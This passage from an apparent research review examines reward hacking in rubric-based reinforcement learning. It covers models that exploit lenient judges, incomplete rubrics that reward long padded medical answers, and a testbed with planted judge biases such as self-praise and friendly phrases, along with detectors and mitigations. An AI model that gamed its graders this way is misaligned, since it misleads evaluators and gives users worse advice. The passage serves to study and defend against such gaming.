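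On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the model trained with the weak judge also improved and then declined. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and ended at 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge's model still finished above its starting score, but training past step 200 erased about a fifth of its gain.

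Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel models scored between 79 and 81. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 in both, so it matched the experts as well as the panel did. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel's verdict may be wrong, so some of the 15–28% may not be exploitation. The result for the weak judge is more reliable, because it agreed with the experts less than the panel did.

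### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what the judge had failed to enforce in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The question about the sprained ankle can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for paracetamol and its maximum daily dose, and the judge passes an answer that only names the drug.
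- **Implicit content treated as explicit (35%).** The criterion asks why ibuprofen is dangerous with kidney disease. The answer advises checking painkillers with a doctor, and the judge infers the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The criterion asks for an examination if the patient can't put weight on the foot. The judge accepts general advice to see a doctor if the ankle gets worse.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge can therefore be expected to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce the first group of mistakes, but not the other two.

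### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A perfect judge would still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the trained model had lost ground:

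| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judging instructions somewhat favour this result. Under them, the judge gives a separate mark for conciseness and should score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but a judge with other instructions might have scored the long answers higher.

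Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers for what they include much more than they penalize them for faults. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead.

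The trained model's results fit this explanation. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score rose most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet those with the same sentence in every answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question only with itself at different stages of training, so that hard questions would not distort the results. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come from writing more, with each claim about as likely to be wrong as before. On HealthBench, where absence criteria carry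 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The reference judgements also come from models, and each setting had only one training run. Later studies address the lack of an intervention and the reliance on single runs.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the explanation by changing the reward. They used the same starting model and medical questions, but added a term for *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so five sentences with the same advice get a fifth each, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. With equal weight on precision and coverage (the usual rubric score), the reward is

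2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

An answer that covers 80% of the rubric, but in which only 30% of the sentences are useful, gets 0.44. An answer that covers 70% of the rubric, with 70% of its sentences useful, gets 0.70, although it would rank lower by the ordinary rubric score.

In comparisons without a rubric, the model trained with the ordinary reward beat the original 10.6% of the time. The model trained with the new reward won 68.0%, with similar coverage and answers 2.6 times shorter. On HealthBench questions, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. This is strong evidence that the missing penalty matters, though the comparison used Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions, which tell the judge to look for the same qualities that the new term rewards. Ryu and colleagues report that their model also beat the original under other instructions.

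*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the reversal with newer models from the same Qwen family, in two sizes and with three training runs per setting. The smaller model's coverage of HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

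The researchers in that study attribute the problem to adding up criteria as well as to the missing penalties. They first edited the untrained model's answers. Naming one more concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. In later runs, they grouped the same criteria and required an answer to meet every criterion in a group, which recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length was a symptom rather than a cause, at least on this measure. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

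The full method, which also adds a condition that voids each group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Ryu and colleagues improved on their starting model, but they measured win rates rather than scores on these criteria, so the two remedies can't be ranked.

The reversal does not occur in every domain. For writing tasks, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other preferred the original in 90% of pairs. Specialists also disagreed about the model in *CLR-voyance* (2026), which was trained with rubrics to make hospital decisions. Spine specialists valued its fuller answers as thorough, while obesity specialists thought the same tendency made its advice too aggressive.

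### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires running three frontier models at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how far the model still is from writing the same answers without the rubric as it would with the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the model answers 300 questions ten times each with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the model finds each of these answers without the rubric and with it:

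gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

The gap is normally negative because the answers come from the version of the model that sees the rubric. It approaches zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop training. Across three model sizes with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while following the training judge lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

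The signal is useful when the judge is weak, but it can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because its target is the answer the model would write for that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even as judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model. The signal is also of little use for a search that doesn't change the model's weights, because the gap would stay the same.

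In a control experiment in medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt. A search that shows its writing model the criteria can therefore reach high coverage immediately, but if the rubric is incomplete, it may reach the damaging region just as quickly.

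### Judges with planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a testbed in which they plant a known bias. One judge scores the answer against its rubric. Another checks for a single irrelevant habit, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

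The researchers planted four habits: using particular words, adding a blessing or similar friendly phrase, praising one's own answer, and following a fixed three-part format. They tested each habit on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, using Qwen3-4B. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the habit had both passed a threshold.

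| Task | Rewarded habit | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was among good and poor answers before gaming began. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in poor ones. Habits that were more common in poor answers took longest to spread, probably because answers with those habits tended to get lower rubric scores. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus.

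Once the model had picked up a habit, how quickly the habit spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, the model followed the three-part format in 66% of attempts and produced the other habits in at least 95%. The format spread slowly, and a bigger bonus did not speed it up. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without gaming, the habit was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

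The damage also varied with the type of bonus. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for friendly phrases, so gaming erased most of the improvement. With a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1, well below its score before this training.

Because the onsets were known, Wang and colleagues could use them to test detectors. They gave a language-model agent the training records, including the answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the habit was and narrowed down when it began. The better version of the agent found all six onsets, and its estimates were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read samples from one step at a time missed three of the six. Gaming is thus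 easier to detect by comparing early and late outputs than by reading any single output, and a search system that stores its old candidates could make the same comparison.

CHERRL's biases are simpler than natural ones. Each run had one bias, a fixed bonus for a feature that a program could recognise. The judge that supplied the "clean" score is also a language model, and all the runs used the same small model. The training step at which gaming began in these runs is therefore not a reliable guide to when it will start elsewhere.

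### Hiding random criteria during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) hides a random part of each rubric whenever the model trains on it. The reward is the usual rubric score, computed from the remaining criteria.

The method grades all 16 answers to a question on the same visible criteria, because otherwise an answer could win just because its criteria were easier. It draws a new set at the next step and always keeps at least three criteria. It adds no judge calls.

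Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate questions with separate rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent, first at the peak and then averaged over steps 400 to 600:

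| Model and subject | Full rubric: peak | Full rubric: late average | About half hidden: peak | About half hidden: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
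| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model lost 16.4 points in science between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Since the peaks are nearly the same, a developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping at the peak than by continuing to train with dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

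When a criterion is hidden, a duplicate can still reward the same thing. If each of the two has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which raises that chance to 50%. In the reported comparisons, it improved the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, and scores can vary by about 3 points between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with ordinary dropout and got late averages of 26.2 and 23.1. The first is 3 points above the run without dropout, but the second is no better. The two Block Dropout runs gave 25.1 and 25.9, so whether Block Dropout beats ordinary dropout here depends on which runs are compared. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute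 to chance, but the gains in medicine are all within the range of variation between repeated runs.

Dropout makes a shortcut less reliable, but it also leaves the rubric's content unchanged, so it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. A search that used dropout would need to rescore the surviving parents on each round's visible criteria, since their old scores would come from a different subset.

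### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for the missing criteria before any training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop in which one language model attacks the rubric and another repairs it:

1. The attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the fault.
2. A judge checks the answer against the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
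3. Another judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. The repairer changes the rubric so that it catches the fault.
5. The answer must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted repair. In the ankle example, answer B would be a successful attack on the rubric with no criterion about ibuprofen, because it scored 10 out of 10 while recommending a dangerous drug. The repair would add the missing criterion.

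Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Averaged over the sets, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

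The method depended on the attacker writing out deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. With a concrete answer, the system can check that the rubric has the gap and that the repair closes it. The same procedure would suit a search with a single rubric, where running several rounds would take little compute compared with scoring thousands of candidates.

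The evidence that RubricArmor prevents gaming during training is weaker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 general chat questions, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its lead held when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting. On the harder part of HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.8 for the best rival.

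However, these are final scores. Yang and colleagues did not track the training score against an independent check, so they can't show that over-optimisation came later or did less harm. Their training was also short, at about 47 updates (three passes over 2,000 questions in batches of 128). In the weak-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, which used batches of about the same size, the panel's score was still rising at step 200. The better rubrics may continue to work under longer training, but these runs were probably too short to test that. The same model also served as the attacker, the repairer and the judge that confirms faults, so any fault it doesn't recognise would remain after every round.

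## Comparisons of automatic evaluators with people and domain experts

Developers usually decide whether to trust a judge by comparing its scores with a reference they already trust, ideally ratings from people. The most common measure is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. A high correlation can come mostly from differences between tasks, which a search never uses because it compares candidates for the same task.

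### Picking the best answer to one prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

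To show what this means for selection, the study defines

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. A judge that always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that does no better than chance has 0%. GPT-5 reached 21.0%. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average, and a recovery of 21% raises this to just 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, while chance alone would give about 25%.

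The main cause is that scores vary more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to the first kind can have a high overall correlation without being able to rank the answers to any single prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up the other 26% and 19%. Since the correlation within prompts was 0.27, these differences contribute only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47.

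Ties made the problem worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly removed most ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. About 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. But where the separate scores had tied and the reference rated one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a token budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

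The choice of test examples matters as much as the choice of measure. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the study's main comparison raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling good answers apart. A developer who validates a judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible stories will get a similarly inflated result. The test should use candidates as close in quality as those the search must separate.

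Stronger judges do better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. For all five judges in this comparison, the within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation. The study estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain.

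The most worrying result came from a pilot that compared several answers from a single model, as best-of-K selection usually does. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts and took its reference labels from GPT-5.2, so the exact figure means little. By the study's own account, its main reference scores are also only proxies for true quality, and people might have preferred different answers. The warning about overall correlation doesn't depend on either set of labels, because it follows from how the two kinds of variation add up.

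### Agreement between physicians and model graders

Medical graders usually give yes-or-no verdicts, which call for other measures. HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, has the largest set of such comparisons. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, it has 48,562 criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria used in that paper describe content to avoid.

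To validate automatic grading, OpenAI had physicians apply some criteria to models' answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, which consisted of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Physicians decided that the criterion was met in 77.0% of verdicts, and they disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

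The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases with the same verdict. It can be misleading here because most verdicts are "met". A judge that always answers "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time, about as often as a second physician would. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two physicians who each answer "met" 77% of the time would agree by chance in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. *Macro-F1* instead checks each verdict separately and averages the two results. For "met", the formula is

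F1 = 2 × (both answer "met") / (2 × (both answer "met") + disagreements),

and the calculation for "not met" is the same. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, uses macro-F1 because it gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is rare. The physicians' figures show how much the choice of measure matters, if every case is treated as having two physicians:

| Compared with one physician | Agreement rate | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
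|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that always answers "met" | 77% | 0 | 0.44 |
| A second physician | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Agnoli and colleagues measured macro-F1 directly on a random sample of 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard grader, scored 0.707 against physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The model therefore agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed among themselves. But the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 general criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency properly, so they give little direct evidence about the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

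### Why disagreement among experts limits the test

Suppose each case has a correct verdict, each physician finds it 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians would then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, close to the observed rate. A perfect judge would disagree with each physician 13% of the time, and a developer who sees only the disagreements couldn't tell whether the judge or the physician was wrong.

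Two automatic judges can agree with physicians equally often on ordinary answers and still make very different kinds of mistakes. One may err at random, while the other always accepts a vague sentence about seeing a doctor. The second judge's mistake would do far more damage in a search, because the search can add that sentence to every candidate.

More physicians would help if their mistakes were independent. Under the assumption above, a majority of three would be right 95% of the time. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few lenient or strict physicians would hardly change the result. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones, though partly because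 the same verdicts were used to measure answer quality. Even full agreement may not help near the end of a search, because if every finalist is clearly good, the physicians will pass them all and their verdicts won't show which is best.

Some disagreement between physicians is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times higher when a question was ambiguous or left out information than when it had no uncertainty, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Spending money on filling in missing facts may be better than spending it on another physician, but ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

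Some benchmarks test whether an automatic grader is as good as a typical expert. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses the macro-F1 between two physicians on 50 cases as its human baseline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two, and a fourth physician settles disagreements. The automatic grader passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample because the interval is wider. Neither benchmark tests the grader on answers that a search has optimised against it.

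An automatic judge's agreement with people also depends on how strictly those people apply a criterion. Agnoli and colleagues let an answer meet a criterion by implication or partial coverage, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues often counted credit given on those grounds as undeserved.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional, uses questions from clinicians at work. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 tasks, drawn from 50 countries and 26 specialties. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that at least three physicians checked every example over three rounds. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the score is also adjusted for length because long answers can influence automatic graders. The adjustment counters the tendency to write long answers, which training with rubrics encouraged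 more than any other habit.

Experts' criteria can be checked against published evidence as well as against other experts. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI benchmarks, used a language model with manual checks to compare 1,135 of the new benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines. It excluded 150 non-medical criteria and found that the guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%), contradicted 28, and did not address 67. The physicians may still be right about some of the 28, because guidelines can be outdated.

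The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this benchmark even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. Physicians' answers are therefore no longer a natural upper limit for medical search. Their criteria can still reveal serious faults, since a physician can recognise a dangerous recommendation without being able to write the best possible answer.

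### Stories and business concepts

Creative work has no guidelines to settle a dispute between a judge and a reader. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six models 160 story tasks, either with all the instructions at once or with new ones arriving over five to nine turns. Language-model judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, rated all 960 pairs of stories from 1 to 5. Three people, whom Singh and colleagues do not describe as professional writers, rated 50 of the pairs without knowing which story was which. The table shows how much higher the stories with complete instructions scored:

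| Quality | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | +0.48 | +0.53 |
| Craft | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| Fit with the genre | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Characters | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Originality | −0.08 | +0.19 |

Judges and people agree about structure. Their originality ratings point in opposite directions, but the evidence for a real conflict is weak because the judges rated many more pairs and the people's confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.38. One possible explanation for the difference is that judges mistake the loose ends of a story written in stages for new ideas. In the StorySpark experiment, people agreed with the judge's ranking on originality but disagreed with it on fascination. It is therefore unwise to assume that judges are reliable on one literary quality and unreliable on another, and each search needs its own human ratings for the qualities it selects on.

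The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation also appears in writing tasks. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models judge texts by 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. Agreement on rankings is enough for a leaderboard, but a search has to choose between individual texts, so the lower figure is closer to what it depends on. The judges also agreed less on the texts of better models. This may be partly a statistical effect, because correlations fall when texts differ less in quality, but it still matters for a search because the texts in its later rounds are similar in quality.

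One task was an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. The judges gave one pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its format and confident forecasts. They all missed China's 2021 ban on this kind of for-profit tutoring. Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9 and treated the legal problem as something the pitch had turned to its advantage.

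A specialist in Chinese education law would have rejected the pitch, but an expert in pitch design might have made the same mistake as the judges. Experts also notice different flaws in a product concept. A designer can recognise an awkward handle and an engineer can recognise a part that will break, but neither knows for certain whether customers will buy the product. A judge that agrees with designers has learned to predict their opinions, which still have to be compared with what customers do.

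### People who score candidates during the search

The most direct way to use experts is to let them choose which candidates survive, but their time limits this approach. StorySpark scored about 1,600 fragments for each genre, so an editor who spent one minute on each would need about 27 hours per genre. Expert selection is practical only when a search has few candidates or when each candidate takes much longer to produce than to judge.

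Both conditions held in *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025). GPT-4 wrote small programs that reward a simulated agent for good behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance from other cars. Each program was used to train a separate agent. People watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the agents, picked the better one in each pair, and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The system turned their choices into Elo ratings, which served as the fitness function, and added their feedback to the prompts for new programs.

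Ten people took part in each generation, and each compared 20 pairs, which meant watching about 25 minutes of video. Training one generation of 16 driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 processors, so human judgement was a small part of the total effort. Sharing the work also kept each person's number of comparisons far below the few hundred judgements at which Takagi's users tired.

A fresh group of people compared the final agents:

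| Driving agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 |
| REvolve with human judgements | 1575 |
| REvolve with an automatic score | 1529 |
| Eureka, which refines only the best program, with human judgements | 1499 |
| Reward program designed by experts | 1397 |

Taken at face value, the 46-point difference between the two versions of REvolve means people would prefer the human-guided agent in 57% of comparisons. The human-guided agents also did better at simulated running and at opening a door with a robotic hand. They even did better on the automatic score, which the other version had selected for directly. People also gave the human-guided version written feedback, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from their choices and how much from their comments. Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice because the searches took so much computing.

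This is good evidence for human judgement as a fitness function, but weaker evidence for domain expertise. The evaluators were volunteers, and most people can recognise jerky driving in a video without the kind of expertise needed to recognise an unsafe drug combination in a fluent answer.

Chen (2026), in *LLM as scheduler*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, put professional coaches into the loop. The system evolves high-intensity interval workouts, which alternate short bursts of hard exercise with rest. In each round, a language model alters the current best workout, and the better of the two versions survives. The thesis offers four ways to decide:

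- A formula scores each workout automatically.
- A person compares the two workouts and can add comments.
- The formula decides most rounds, and a person decides at regular intervals.
- A language model compares the workouts in the role of a professional trainer.

Four coaches used the second mode to design a workout for women aged 20 to 30 with no training experience. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the final workouts an average of 5.50 for overall quality and 5.75 for professionalism. The lowest mark, 4.50, was for how accurately the system responded to their feedback. Coaches also found the workouts too uniform, since the system mostly produced short, timed intervals and left out other common formats.

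Experts can't make up for a narrow supply of candidates by choosing among them. If both workouts have the wrong format, the coach can only keep the less unsuitable one and hope the model responds correctly to the comment. The coaches did not rate workouts from the other three modes, so the experiment doesn't show whether their choices were better than the formula's. Three of the four coaches preferred to combine the system's suggestions with their own expertise, and one preferred to design workouts entirely by hand.

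### Experts who write criteria and label examples

Once an expert has written a criterion, a judge can apply it to every candidate, so a few hundred physicians can influence searches with millions of answers. Experts also seem more likely than models to include penalties, which made up a larger share of the total weight in HealthBench's rubrics than in the model-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training.

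The weakness of this role is that experts must anticipate mistakes, so they need to revise their criteria after seeing some candidates. The thesis shows a simpler problem with targets set in advance. Its formula gives the highest score for power to workouts near 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a workout that users find more demanding than that loses points, even if they like it that way.

Experts can also label an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples with trusted labels for testing evaluators. One use is to correct a judge's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a method called prediction-powered inference, which computes

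corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − experts' rate on the anchor set).

Suppose an automatic judge approves 80% of 1,000 patient leaflets. On another 100 leaflets, the judge approves 78 and experts approve 63. Subtracting this 15-point difference gives a corrected approval rate of 80 − (78 − 63) = 65%. Chen and colleagues prove that this method gives more precise estimates than an older correction based on the judge's error rates for good and bad examples.

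The corrected rate can be only slightly more precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. If the judge and the experts disagree on 19 of the 100 leaflets, the margin of error is about 8.4 percentage points, compared with 9.5 without the judge. The method also assumes that the anchor examples are a random sample of the leaflets being evaluated. The winners of a search are not chosen at random, so a correction estimated from ordinary leaflets can be far too small for them.

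A corrected average doesn't improve the ranking of the candidates either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found the same limit with a more flexible, order-preserving correction, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged. In a search, an anchor set is more useful for choosing between judges. For this, experts should rank several similar candidates for each task, including some from late rounds of earlier searches.

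### Experts who audit the winners

Auditing requires the least work from experts per search, because they examine only the results. It is also the only one of these roles that shows them the candidates most likely to have exploited the evaluator. If experts find no serious fault in 30 randomly chosen winners, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate of such faults is still almost 10%. With 100 winners, it falls to 3%. These limits assume that the experts would recognise a fault.

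Experts may misjudge polished work. Agnoli and colleagues cite a systematic review which suggested that people find AI-written health misinformation more credible than misinformation written by people. That evidence concerns readers in general, but physicians and editors also work under time pressure, and a search that rewards a professional tone will give them text without the usual signs of carelessness. An expert who looks up the law behind a pitch or the guideline behind a dose is harder to mislead than one who gives an overall impression. Mixing the search's winners with unselected candidates and hiding which is which also helps, because it keeps experts from expecting the winners to be better.

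Some faults appear only when people use the output. For the Leiden thesis, nine people performed two evolved workouts, which the formula had scored at 0.890 and 0.387. Both workouts received an average rating of 7.56 out of 10 for overall quality. Three people preferred the first, three preferred the second, and three rated them equally. When Chen recalculated the formula with the participants' own ratings and measured heart rates, the scores were 0.786 and 0.769. Chen takes the unchanged order as support for the formula, but the gap had shrunk from 0.503 to 0.017, which is far too small to be reliable with nine people.

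The heart rates help explain why the automatic scores were unreliable. The language model predicted that the pulse would rise and fall in the same way with each interval, but the measured rates tended to level off after several intervals. It also predicted higher rates for the second workout than the participants recorded. Their consumer devices were imprecise, but the pattern appeared in both workouts, and nobody could have discovered it by reading the plans.

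## Gaming seen in search systems in use

In some of the experiments described so far, researchers planted a bias in the judge or hid tests from the search so that they could catch gaming. In other cases, people only wanted a better construction, schedule or prompt, and found that their system had raised its score without doing the task. These reports lack controls, but they show which loopholes a search finds when nobody has planted one.

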